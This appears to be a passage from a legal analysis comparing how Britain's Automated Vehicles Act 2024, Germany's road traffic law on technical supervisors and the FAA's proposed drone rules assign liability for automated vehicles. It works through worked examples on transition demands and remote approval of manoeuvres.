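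Cummings argued in the Bloomberg interview that Tesla had escaped responsibility by using the driver as a scapegoat, and that self-driving would leave it without one. This is largely true of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas. Tesla built the car, wrote the software and runs the service, so an injured cyclist has one obvious company to sue. When a Tesla is privately owned, its owner is still the driver.

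Motorhead found five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and took them as a reason to doubt Tesla's claim that its robotaxis are level 4. Whether that is fair depends on what the operators did. A remote worker can move a level 4 car after it has stopped without affecting its classification. But if a remote worker had to take over to avoid a collision, the car was relying on a human in a way that level 4 rules out. And if a remote worker was steering when a car hit something, Tesla could not easily argue that the software was the operator under Texas law.

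## Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: the user-in-charge

Anyone using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Great Britain would legally be the driver, as in California. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes the legal position only of people in cars that pass its "self-driving test", and a car that needs a human monitor fails. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez as a monitor, so the Act would not have changed her legal position either.

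To be authorised as self-driving, a car must be able to drive to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary judges each self-driving feature separately. The authorisation must state where and in what conditions the feature may drive, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a human on board who can take over. The government, rather than the manufacturer, therefore decides whether the person in the seat still counts as driving.

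### Three new roles

In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, to review the rules for self-driving vehicles. Their final report, in January 2022, proposed three new "legal actors", as an overview from the Scottish Law Commission called them. The barrister McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, saw in the proposals a shift away from the human driver as the main focus of accountability. Parliament adopted all three roles:

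1. The user-in-charge is the person able to take control of an authorised vehicle while a feature that needs such a person is driving.
2. The authorised self-driving entity is the company, or occasionally the individual, with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. Every authorised vehicle must have one at all times, and a public register must name it.
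3. The no-user-in-charge operator is a licensed business that detects and deals with problems on journeys where nobody on board needs to be able to drive. The people inside are only passengers.

Both the entity and the operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. One company can be both, and a robotaxi firm that develops its own software probably would be.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission at first proposed that a user-in-charge could stand outside the car, within sight of it. Their interim paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2021), reports that this caused "considerable confusion and concern", partly because no one was developing a product that worked this way. The Act requires the user-in-charge to be in the vehicle.

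### Immunity for the way the car drives

Under section 47, in Part 2 of the Act (*Criminal liability for vehicle use*), a user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". Prosecutors therefore cannot charge the user-in-charge if the car speeds, runs a red light or fails to indicate. The immunity also covers dangerous driving and causing death by dangerous driving. It does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge still commits the offence of being over the limit.

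The occupant also has no general duty to intervene. The Commissions proposed that a user-in-charge should have to do so only after a clear and timely transition demand. An occupant who received no demand, saw the car heading for a cyclist and did nothing would therefore seem to commit no driving offence. This is uncomfortable, but a duty to step in whenever something looked wrong would in practice require every owner to watch the road, as Vasquez was employed to do.

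Section 47 also protects people for a while after they take over. If the car does something that leads to an offence after the handover, the person is immune unless their own driving also contributed by falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver. The Commissions had originally suggested a stricter test, which protected people only if a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence, but many of those they consulted thought it too hard to meet.

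The difference matters to someone who takes the wheel two seconds before a collision, reacts sensibly and chooses the wrong manoeuvre. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on implementing the Act, still describes the rule in roughly its older form. A court would apply the words of the Act, but a motorist who relied on the department's summary would underestimate the protection.

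### Four exceptions

Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations.

1. **An expired transition demand.** The car has properly asked the user-in-charge to take over, and the time allowed has run out.
2. **Parking.** The car has stopped somewhere illegal and the user-in-charge has chosen to get out and leave it there.
3. **Tolls and charges.** The car has entered a toll road or charging zone and nobody has paid.
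4. **Interference.** The feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because the user-in-charge, or somebody else with their knowledge, deliberately tampered with the vehicle's equipment.

The exceptions for parking and tolls are hardly controversial, because a human can easily deal with both. The exception for interference is much narrower than Tennessee's. A British user-in-charge who forgets to clean a camera keeps the immunity, while an owner in Tennessee may lose protection by failing to follow the manufacturer's instructions.

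However, the Act makes it a separate offence to be the user-in-charge of a car whose dangerous state would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was switched on. The Commissions had heard that ordinary people could not be expected to judge whether a complicated vehicle was roadworthy or had the right software. Limiting the offence to obvious dangers addresses most of this concern, since a missing wheel nut might count and a faulty update almost certainly would not.

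### A driver for every other purpose

Under section 49, the user-in-charge is the driver "for the purposes of any enactment". This deeming clause keeps every duty that section 47 does not remove. According to the Department for Transport, the person must hold a licence and stay awake, in the driving seat and within the alcohol and drug limits. They must report accidents to the police, and the Commissions' consultees agreed that the person should make sure children wear seat belts. The user-in-charge may look away from the road and use a built-in screen, which switches off when the car sends a transition demand, but may not use a mobile phone.

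A law that treats someone as a driver could make that person responsible for everything the car does. Section 49 therefore treats users-in-charge as drivers who behaved as they actually did, and attributes the car's behaviour to them only if they caused it. The American clauses described earlier lack this qualification but need it less, because they mostly name the software or a company. Ministers can also change or clarify how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge, so Parliament does not have to anticipate every difficult case.

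A person who climbs into the back seat while the car is driving itself keeps the driver's duties until someone else takes over or the feature is switched off. They seem to lose the user-in-charge's immunity, however, because they are no longer in a position to control the car. They may also commit a new offence of using a vehicle with nobody able to drive it and no licensed operator overseeing it.

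The heaviest prison terms in the Act apply to individuals who misuse a car, rather than to people in the companies behind it:

| Offence | Who can commit it | Maximum term | Maximum if somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a vehicle with nobody able to drive it and no licensed oversight | Anyone who uses it or permits its use | 2 years | Life |
| Using a self-driving car in an obviously dangerous state | User-in-charge | 2 years | Life |
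| Giving the government false safety information, or withholding it | The self-driving entity or operator, and in some cases its staff | 5 years | 14 years, if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of incident |

### Proving the immunity

Under section 51, anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time and had not let a valid transition demand expire. Ordinarily, this means proving that the software was driving, which an occupant can hardly do from memory alone.

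The car's records will be the evidence of whether the human or the self-driving feature was driving. The Commissions recommended storing the date, time and place whenever the feature is switched on or off, the car issues a transition demand or it detects a collision. They suggested keeping the data for 39 months, long enough to cover the three-year limit for injury claims. The Department for Transport is considering this period and a duty to share the data with insurers. A defendant will need the same records, but the company that holds them may prefer to show that the human was driving. The Act lets ministers require companies to share information with public authorities and private businesses, but does not give an accused motorist an express right to it.

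A user-in-charge keeps their immunity after the government suspends or withdraws the car's authorisation if they could not reasonably have known about it.

### A transition demand, second by second

The main international benchmark for handovers is UN Regulation 157, a technical rule for systems that keep a car in its lane. It gives the human at least 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand. If the human doesn't respond, the car slowly stops in its lane with its hazard lights on. The British Act adds that the car must keep driving itself safely and legally during the transition period, tell the occupant when the period ends, and "deal safely" with a failure to take over.

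Suppose Britain adopted the 10-second minimum. A car driving itself on a motorway meets rain too heavy for it to handle and signals its occupant to take over. Of three possible occupants, Anna takes the wheel after 6 seconds, Ben takes it after 14, and Carl, who is asleep, never does.

During the first 10 seconds, all three are immune for as long as the car is driving itself. If it drifts into a motorcyclist at second 4, the self-driving entity answers to the regulator. Anna becomes the driver at second 6. If she hits someone at second 7 because the car had already begun a bad lane change, she is protected as long as she drove reasonably after taking over. If she swerves at second 9 without checking her mirror, she is liable like any other driver.

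Ben and Carl lose their immunity at second 10. The Department for Transport takes this to mean that the occupant becomes responsible for the driving, including the consequences of not taking over. The Act may be less severe than that, because section 49 still applies, so a court would not automatically attribute the car's movements to Ben. Prosecutors would probably have to argue that sitting for four seconds without touching the controls was careless driving. That case would be easier to make against Carl, since a user-in-charge has to stay awake.

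Section 48(2) preserves the immunity, however, if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an occupant who does not respond. A car that brakes violently in front of a lorry at second 12 may well have failed in this way, and Ben would then be immune even though he ignored the demand.

| Moment of the collision | Occupant | Self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| Second 4, car driving | Immune | Answers to the regulator |
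| Second 7, result of the car's earlier lane change | Anna immune if she drove reasonably | Answers to the regulator |
| Second 9, Anna swerves carelessly | Anna liable as driver | Not responsible for her driving |
| Second 12, car slows and stops as required | Ben and Carl open to prosecution for failing to take over | Open to sanctions if the car committed a traffic infraction |
| Second 12, car copes unsafely | Ben and Carl immune | Answers to the regulator |
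| Second 15, Ben drives badly after taking over | Ben liable as driver | Not responsible for his driving |

The burden of proof also changes at this point. If Ben argues that the demand was defective, for example because the warning was too faint to notice, he has to prove it. If he argues that the car handled the situation unsafely afterward, he only needs enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The second rule is generous and probably right, since Ben cannot be expected to know how the car should have behaved.

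The drafting may be slightly unfair to Anna, who took over before the transition period ended, as the demand required. The exception for an expired demand applies to any offence after that period ends, so read literally, it could remove her protection at second 10 even if the car's earlier lane change caused a collision at second 11. A court would probably avoid this result by treating the demand as satisfied once she took the wheel.

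Britain has not fixed the length of the transition period. The Act requires only that it give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare and take control, and the government asked in its call for evidence whether to set a minimum and what it should be. Many people the Commissions consulted doubted that 10 seconds was enough, and a government-commissioned review of takeover studies found no single accepted figure. If the period had been 20 seconds, Ben would still have been immune when he took the wheel.

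The draft of the new UN regulation on automated driving also leaves the period to the manufacturer, who must justify it in a safety case. If Britain did the same, the manufacturer would propose when its own customer becomes criminally responsible for the driving. The government would still have to approve the period, but the manufacturer's role in choosing it is a good reason to set a minimum in law.

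The law firm Freshfields (2022) expected handovers to make it difficult to divide responsibility between the company and the occupant. The barrister Milligan (2024) is more optimistic in *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. She thinks that because systems must cope with an unresponsive occupant, only highly capable ones will be authorised in practice. If she is right, most failed handovers will end with the car stopped and no one prosecuted.

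### Journeys with no user-in-charge

When nobody on board can take over, the licensed operator must respond if the car breaks down, passengers need help or the police want it moved. The Department for Transport expects operators to use remote assistants and, to a limited extent, remote drivers. California makes the same distinction. An assistant's tasks "should not be safety critical", and the software should keep final responsibility for how the car drives. The department has asked how many vehicles one assistant should support and whether to regulate working hours. Operators may contract out remote work but remain legally responsible for it, which avoids some of the difficulty of pursuing an employee overseas.

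If a car commits a traffic infraction wholly because the company licensed as its operator broke the licensing rules, the Act bars the government from fining the self-driving entity for it. The entity can still be fined if the operator's breach was only part of the cause.

### What the company faces

A self-driving entity commits no traffic offence when its car drives badly. The car has committed a "traffic infraction", meaning something that would be an offence or attract a penalty charge if a human were in control. The regulator can then use several powers against the company:

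- a compliance notice, which orders it to take steps to prevent similar infractions
- a redress notice, which orders it to put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or even annoyance to road users
- a fine, which can grow daily if the company is still failing to comply with a requirement
- a change to the authorisation, or its suspension or withdrawal

The law allows any of these measures, including suspension, after a single infraction, and the government can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. Ministers have yet to set the maximum fine. The call for evidence listed fixed limits from £10 million to more than £25 million, as well as a possible limit based on a percentage of turnover. Data protection law uses a turnover-based limit, with a maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

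Companies face criminal penalties under the Act mainly for dishonesty and obstruction. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide such information when required, unless it proves it took all reasonable precautions. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone, the offence is aggravated. In Britain, a self-driving entity that misled the regulator about a crash, as California officials accused Cruise of doing, could face prosecution as well as the loss of its authorisation.

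A senior manager who consents to or connives in the offence is also guilty of it. Ministers can require each company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, the nominee is guilty too, unless they prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions. The nominee must agree to take the role, but a company could still choose a junior employee with little power to make engineers hand over data. The defence should protect a conscientious nominee, but it would be better for the regulations to require someone senior.

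### Sanctions in place of prosecution

A driver who kills a cyclist through careless driving can go to prison. If an authorised car does the same, the user-in-charge is immune and the company may receive a notice and a fine. A bereaved family can see this as a privilege for manufacturers, who have replaced the person the state would have prosecuted. The government also intends to start with informal advice and warnings where it considers them appropriate.

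The Law Commissions replied that criminal cases are expensive, slow and uncertain in outcome, whereas a regulator with a range of sanctions can respond quickly and proportionately. According to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the regulator would aim to work with the company so that the matter "does not recur". American experience supports much of this. Vasquez's prosecution was slow and did not correct Uber's software, while California's freeway ban stopped Waymo's cars within days. A large fine or a suspended fleet would probably also hurt a company more than probation hurt Kevin Aziz Riad.

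The reply works less well for a company that knew its car was dangerous and did not hide it. If a company reports that its software sometimes misses pedestrians in the rain, but the regulator is slow to act and a pedestrian dies, the offences about safety information do not apply because the company told the truth. Prosecutors could still consider the existing offence of corporate manslaughter, since the immunity in section 47 protects only individuals. But that offence requires a gross breach of duty with senior management substantially involved, and is much harder to prove than careless driving.

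The arrangement also relies heavily on the regulator's willingness to use its powers. The Vehicle Certification Agency is to authorise the cars and will probably share in policing them, so it may sometimes have to decide that its own approval was a mistake. A company cannot be both fined by the regulator and convicted for the same failure to disclose safety information, so an early fine, imposed before anyone understood how serious the concealment was, might prevent a criminal trial.

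### The insurer pays first

Compensation does not depend on any of this. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must pay people who suffer loss in an accident the car caused while driving itself. If the family's car had run the red light in Nottingham instead of Nashville, the cyclist would have claimed directly from its insurer, without having to prove that the software was defective or anybody was careless.

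The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver. That dispute may be long and technical, but it takes place between businesses, after the victim has been paid. The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame. Milligan points out that the 2018 Act changed who has to argue about whether a driver or manufacturer is ultimately liable, but not the rules that decide it.

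Ordinary motor insurance covers a driver's liability to others but not usually the driver's own injuries. Under the rule, the user-in-charge can also claim, like any other victim, for injuries suffered while the software is driving, although a court might reduce the award if, for instance, they had failed to install an update. In the example above, Ben could probably claim for injuries at second 12, but a court might reduce his award because he ignored the demand. At second 15 he would be an ordinary driver and could not claim from his own insurer without extra cover.

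These provisions came into force in April 2021, before the Commissions had finished their report. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, is still working with the government on a way for victims of uninsured self-driving cars to get compensation.

### What is in force

Most of the scheme is not yet operating. Part 2, which contains the user-in-charge's immunity, was not in force when the law firm Simmons & Simmons reviewed the Act in July 2026, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The call for evidence, which covers transition demands, closed on 5 March 2026, and the government had not responded by 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

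The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. It consulted on a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) from June to September. The draft would hold self-driving cars to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. William Widen and Philip Koopman want American courts to apply a similar standard after a crash, whereas the British government would apply it mainly before a car is allowed on the road. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the British standard too low for a machine. The government argues that it is already higher than the standard of an average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles do not cover the handover to a user-in-charge, which the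 government has left to other rules.

Permits for driverless passenger services came first, on 15 May 2026, and the government opened applications for a pilot scheme a week later. Operators need consent from local authorities or transport bodies for many of these services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examines the criteria for giving consent in London, including road danger and the effect on taxi drivers.

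From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to British users may apply terms such as "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself" only to vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. They may still use such terms to describe a single function, as in "autonomous emergency braking". The name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) contains a protected term, so Tesla would probably have to rename the system or obtain authorisation before advertising it in Britain. "Autopilot" is not a protected term, but the Act also makes it an offence to mislead users into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself, whatever words the company uses.

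These rules matter more in Britain than they would elsewhere, because a driver who wrongly believes the software is driving does not have the user-in-charge's immunity.

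## Germany's road traffic law: the technical supervisor

Under a 2017 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, anyone who switches on an automated driving function remains the driver, though with lighter duties, and has no immunity like that of the British user-in-charge. A 2021 amendment created the technical supervisor, a role outside the vehicle, for vehicles that need no driver.

### A driver who may look away

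Driving at SAE level 3 was previously unlawful in Germany, or at least legally doubtful, according to a 2018 paper by researchers at the Deutscher Bundestag. Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act, in force since 21 June 2017, made it lawful as long as the driver uses the function as intended. For example, a driver may not use a motorway system on a country road. The car must be able to follow traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, recognise when a human needs to steer and give the driver enough warning.

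Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay ready to take over. They must take over without delay when the car signals them to, and also when they know or should know that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. The second duty goes further than British law, under which the occupant can generally wait for a transition demand. If thick fog settled on a motorway and a faulty sensor failed to register it, the German driver would have to notice the fog and take the wheel. It is hard to say how much a driver lawfully reading an email should notice, and a court would have to decide case by case.

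The driver can also still face claims for damages. German law presumes that a driver was at fault in an accident unless they prove that they took proper care. To help settle such disputes, a level 3 car must record its position, when the system was driving and any takeover requests. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, a 2022 study for innocam.NRW, a German research network, listed the driver's remaining liability among the reasons why manufacturers had not yet introduced level 3 cars. This was one researcher's inference, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW later gave other reasons for dropping level 3.

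### The supervisor's four duties

The 2021 amendment added sections 1d to 1l, which allow level 4 vehicles to drive without a driver inside an operating area that the state authority has approved. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises the original approach as "no driver" and "no remote driving", with technical supervision in line with the Vienna Convention. In 2021, the amendment to the convention's driver rule had not yet taken effect, so having a human who could stop the vehicle presumably made the scheme easier to defend.

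The supervisor must be a natural person, not a company, whereas Britain licenses businesses to oversee journeys with no user-in-charge. Passengers can also deactivate the vehicle, but this does not make them supervisors because they cannot approve manoeuvres.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill for the amendment, lists four duties:

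1. The supervisor must release the vehicle for an alternative manoeuvre when it proposes one and its data make it possible to judge the situation.
2. The supervisor must deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
3. The supervisor must assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any steps that road safety requires.
4. If the vehicle enters a "minimal-risk condition", meaning that it stops in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and make the scene safe.

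The vehicle triggers each of these duties. The supervisor does not have to watch the road, since the vehicle must manage "without permanent monitoring". The CMS guide to German law therefore somewhat overstates the duty when it says that the supervisor "must monitor the vehicle". Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to notice whatever its software missed, whereas a German supervisor only has to respond when called, which is a much more realistic demand on human attention. The drawback is that no human has a duty to notice a mistake that the vehicle fails to detect.

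*Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, the Bundesregierung's official answers about the law, explains that only the vehicle's own functions steer it, so the supervisor never does. In some situations the supervisor may choose a manoeuvre instead of accepting a proposed one, but the vehicle must check the manoeuvre and stop if it would endanger people. The role therefore resembles California's remote assistant, with more of its duties written into statute.

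### Qualifications and the number of vehicles

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that implements the 2021 amendment, sets much stricter requirements for supervisors than California does for remote assistants. A supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle, and hold a driving licence for its class. The authorities also check for a criminal record and disqualify anyone with more than three points on their driving record.

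According to the Deutscher Bundestag, companies told researchers at the Fraunhofer IAO institute that these requirements were too high. The companies have a point, because an engineering degree helps someone diagnose a failing sensor but is little help in judging from a camera image whether a cyclist is hidden behind a van.

The supervisor may use helpers if the vehicle's holder agrees. Helpers don't need a degree, but they need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, and must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test with simulated breakdowns. Those with the right driving licence may approve manoeuvres. The employee who approves a manoeuvre may therefore not be the supervisor named on the permit application. The Act places the duties on the supervisor, so a court would probably ask whether the supervisor chose and instructed the helper carefully, and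 judge the helper's own mistake under general law.

One person may supervise several vehicles, because the Act does not require constant monitoring and the ordinance's rules on supervisors set no maximum. The holder must provide suitable rooms and computer systems and declare that it meets the staffing requirements. The state authority can check this and attach conditions to its approval of the operating area, which seems to let it limit the number of vehicles. It would be simpler to have a national rule, or at least a duty to show that supervisors can respond in time when several vehicles stop at once.

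### Who pays

An injured person will normally claim from the holder's insurer, because the holder is strictly liable. The only general exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The Deutscher Bundestag notes that a fault in the vehicle's automation does not usually count as force majeure.

The 2021 amendment extended the €10 million liability limit for personal injury in automated driving to vehicles without a driver. German law exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from the holder's strict liability, which would have covered some slow driverless shuttles. The amendment, introduced as a federal government bill, removed this exemption for any vehicle driving autonomously.

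| Who may be liable | What the injured person has to prove | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | That the vehicle's operation caused the harm | Holder's insurer, up to the limit |
| Driver of a level 3 car | Fault is presumed, and the driver can disprove it | Holder's insurer |
| Technical supervisor | That the supervisor carelessly breached a duty | Insurance that the holder must buy |
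| Manufacturer | That the vehicle was defective, or that the manufacturer was careless | Manufacturer or its insurer |

The supervisor is harder to hold liable than a driver, because the injured person has to prove fault. But the €10 million limit does not apply to a claim based on fault, so somebody with catastrophic injuries might still have reason to bring one. Compulsory insurance protects both the supervisor and the injured person, since few employees could pay such an award.

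The holder has its own duties and can face a separate claim for breaching them. It must have the vehicle inspected before each day's service, starting with a test drive and covering the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors, and must have a full inspection done every 90 days. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, show that its electronics and radio link are secure, train the people who operate it and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements.

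If the software caused the accident, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, these claims are often slow or fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. A new EU directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, clarifies that software is a product and eases the burden of proof in very complex cases. In the meantime, insurers and holders may pay for some of the manufacturers' mistakes.

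### A solid line and a cyclist

Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down van and can only pass it by crossing a solid line, which traffic rules forbid. The shuttle stops, switches on its hazard lights and sends its supervisor, Lena, camera images and a proposal to go around the van. Lena speaks to the passengers, finds out why the shuttle stopped and records the reason, as the ordinance requires before she can end the stop. She then approves the manoeuvre. The shuttle pulls out and hits an oncoming cyclist.

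The holder's insurer pays the cyclist, whatever Lena saw. Her own position depends on her screen.

| What the images showed | Lena | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist approaching | At fault, and open to prosecution | Possibly liable, since the shuttle should also have seen the cyclist |
| The van hiding the oncoming lane | Probably at fault for approving without enough information | Possibly liable if the shuttle pulled out too fast to stop |
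| A clear road, with the cyclist arriving later | Probably not at fault | Probably the main target if the shuttle could have braked |

The second case is the hardest on Lena. The shuttle proposed the manoeuvre and chose the images, but she had a duty to approve the manoeuvre only if the data let her judge the situation. If she could not see the oncoming lane, she should have refused. The holder must store the times of approvals and the commands sent to the vehicle, so an investigator could tell when she approved the manoeuvre, though perhaps not how carefully she looked.

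Lena's approval does not excuse the shuttle's driving. The ordinance requires the vehicle to detect other road users, predict their movements and brake or swerve to avoid them. A manufacturer that blamed her for the whole collision would have to explain why its vehicle relied on her to spot a cyclist.

### Criminal liability

A driver who crossed the line and hit the cyclist could be prosecuted for causing bodily harm by negligence or, if the cyclist died, for negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. These offences apply to everyone, including Lena. But the German Criminal Code's offences of drink-driving and endangering road traffic apply only to a person driving a vehicle, and Lena was not driving. If she had been drunk at her desk, she would probably not have committed the drink-driving offence, whereas a drunk British user-in-charge would. The 2021 amendment allows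 fines for breaches of the ordinance, which can include the supervisor's obligations.

If the shuttle ran a red light without requesting approval, there would be no driver to fine and usually no reason to blame Lena. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) would have to deal with the manufacturer through the vehicle's permit. The KBA can suspend the permit while it investigates, and a manufacturer that challenges a revocation cannot keep its vehicles running in the meantime, so the KBA can act faster than the Texas authorities. The German ordinance requires the KBA to revoke a permit if it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. No vehicle could pass that test if the KBA applied it literally, so the KBA will have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

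Critics of the role object that the supervisor is held responsible for decisions made with limited information. Lena has not been following the journey, she sees only what the cameras show, and she may have other vehicles waiting. Refusing is not always easy either. If the stopped shuttle endangers traffic, the ordinance requires its immediate removal from the road, so a supervisor with traffic building up behind the shuttle has a strong incentive to approve. The industry association Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls for bringing the removal rule closer to the one for ordinary vehicles.

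Defenders of the law can reply that the holder pays regardless of fault and must insure the supervisor. This makes Lena much less exposed financially, but it does not protect her from a criminal conviction or sentence. The condition that the data must allow a judgement protects her better, but only if her employer lets her refuse without penalty and prosecutors consider how many vehicles she was handling.

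### Permits so far

Nobody has tested these rules in regular service. On 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) told the Bundestag's researchers that no vehicle in Germany had a level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing level 3 or 4 functions, and about 15 driverless bus and shuttle projects were running in public transport. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen planned to start robotaxi services during 2026.

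The rules for testing autonomous vehicles are stricter than those for regular operation. The supervisor of a test vehicle must be on site and monitor it permanently, which is close to the job Vasquez had. Regular operation would remove both requirements, so the tests will not show whether a remote supervisor makes good decisions.

Companies mostly blame the slow start on the lack of common European rules. Richard Damm, the KBA's president, also wants simpler approval of vehicles and operating areas. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, Damm (2026) asked parliament to adapt the rules on driving and rest times for driverless vehicles. This could make driverless lorries cheaper to run, but the supervisors' working hours would then deserve separate attention.

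### Driving from a control centre

Germany has a separate ordinance for remote drivers. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and allows trials for five years (CMS, *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*). The Berlin company Vay plans to use remote drivers to deliver rental cars to customers' doors (heise online, *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*).

Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's note on the ordinance, describes the remote operator as a human driver who controls the vehicle over a wireless connection. Lena and a remote driver could therefore sit in the same control centre, look at similar camera images and have different legal positions. If the remote driver hit the cyclist, the driving offences would probably apply, and in a civil claim the law would presume the driver's fault. Lena faces no such presumption because the shuttle steers itself.

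The boundary between supervisor and driver is less firm when a vehicle breaks down. If a defect caused the stop, the 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. While driving the defective vehicle, the supervisor is presumably an ordinary driver, with an ordinary driver's liability.

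## Drone rules: from the remote pilot to the company

Germany's technical supervisor is a named person with an engineering qualification, whereas the United States is moving toward making companies, rather than individuals, responsible for drone flights. Its rule for small drones makes one licensed pilot responsible for each flight. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule for flights beyond a pilot's sight that would put most of this responsibility on a company, and nobody involved in the flight would need a pilot's licence.

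### One pilot for each flight

The current rule, Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, covers most non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. As published in the Federal Register (2016), it requires every flight to have a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible for" the drone's operation and has final authority over it. The pilot must also make sure that the drone would not unduly endanger anyone if it went out of control for any reason. A software fault therefore does not fully excuse the pilot, who should have chosen a route on which a failing drone would do little harm.

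A person without a remote pilot certificate may operate a drone's controls only if the remote pilot in command supervises them directly and can take over immediately, according to the rule's text on Rupprecht Law's website. Applicants for the certificate take a test on airspace and regulations but do not have to show that they can fly. The certificate is the FAA's evidence that a pilot knows the rules, and the agency can suspend or revoke it if the pilot breaks them.

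The FAA can also fine the pilot. In 2020 it proposed a penalty of about $182,000 against a Philadelphia man who streamed his drone flights over the city on YouTube. The sum was large because the agency counted separate violations on each of many flights.

Part 107 requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and to fly only one at a time. The FAA can waive both requirements, and companies that inspect pipelines or power lines depend on these waivers. The training company Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 waivers. But the pilot's direct responsibility is not on the list of provisions the FAA can waive, so a company with permission to fly dozens of drones out of sight must still name a pilot in command who is directly responsible for them.

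### The proposed roles

The FAA (2025) has proposed a new Part 108 for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, at or below 400 feet. Some of the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. The FAA would stop granting Part 107 waivers for such flights, so over time they would no longer have a remote pilot in command.

The operator, usually a company, would need a permit for smaller operations or a certificate for larger and riskier ones. A permit for package delivery, for example, would cover up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each. A certificate would remove the limit on fleet size but require a safety management system, a documented process for finding and reducing risks. The FAA would also have to approve the area where the operator flies.

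| | Operator | Operations supervisor | Flight coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is | Usually a company | The person in charge of all the company's drone flights | The person who oversees particular flights as they happen |
| What they must know | Airspace restrictions and hazards along the route | The regulations, company policy and the requirements of each aircraft | The regulations and the drone's limits, with five hours' recent experience on the model |
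| Federal approval | Permit or certificate | No pilot certificate | No pilot certificate |
| Part in the flight | Provides the staff, drones and procedures | Has final authority but does not handle the drone | Can send simple commands |

The company would decide whether its supervisor and coordinators were qualified, and coordinators would not have to take a federal test of aviation knowledge. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes this as moving responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the organisation and its managers. The Transportation Security Administration could still check the staff's immigration status, fingerprints and criminal records, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

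Under the proposal, one person near the top of the company, the operations supervisor, would still resemble a pilot in command. The supervisor would be "directly responsible for" the safe operation of all the company's drones and have the final authority over it, which is almost the same wording that Part 107 uses for the pilot. But a Part 107 pilot is responsible for a flight they are conducting, whereas a supervisor might be responsible for hundreds of flights a day without watching any of them. This is fair to the extent that the supervisor controls training and staffing, but it would be less fair if the employer refused to pay for another coordinator.

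### What a coordinator can do

The fact sheet says that coordinators would oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary to keep them safe. However, the drone news site DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA as explaining that the rule would not permit designs that depend on a stick, throttle or hand controller. Coordinators could use buttons or a touchscreen to change a drone's speed, altitude or heading, and the software would work out how to carry out the command.

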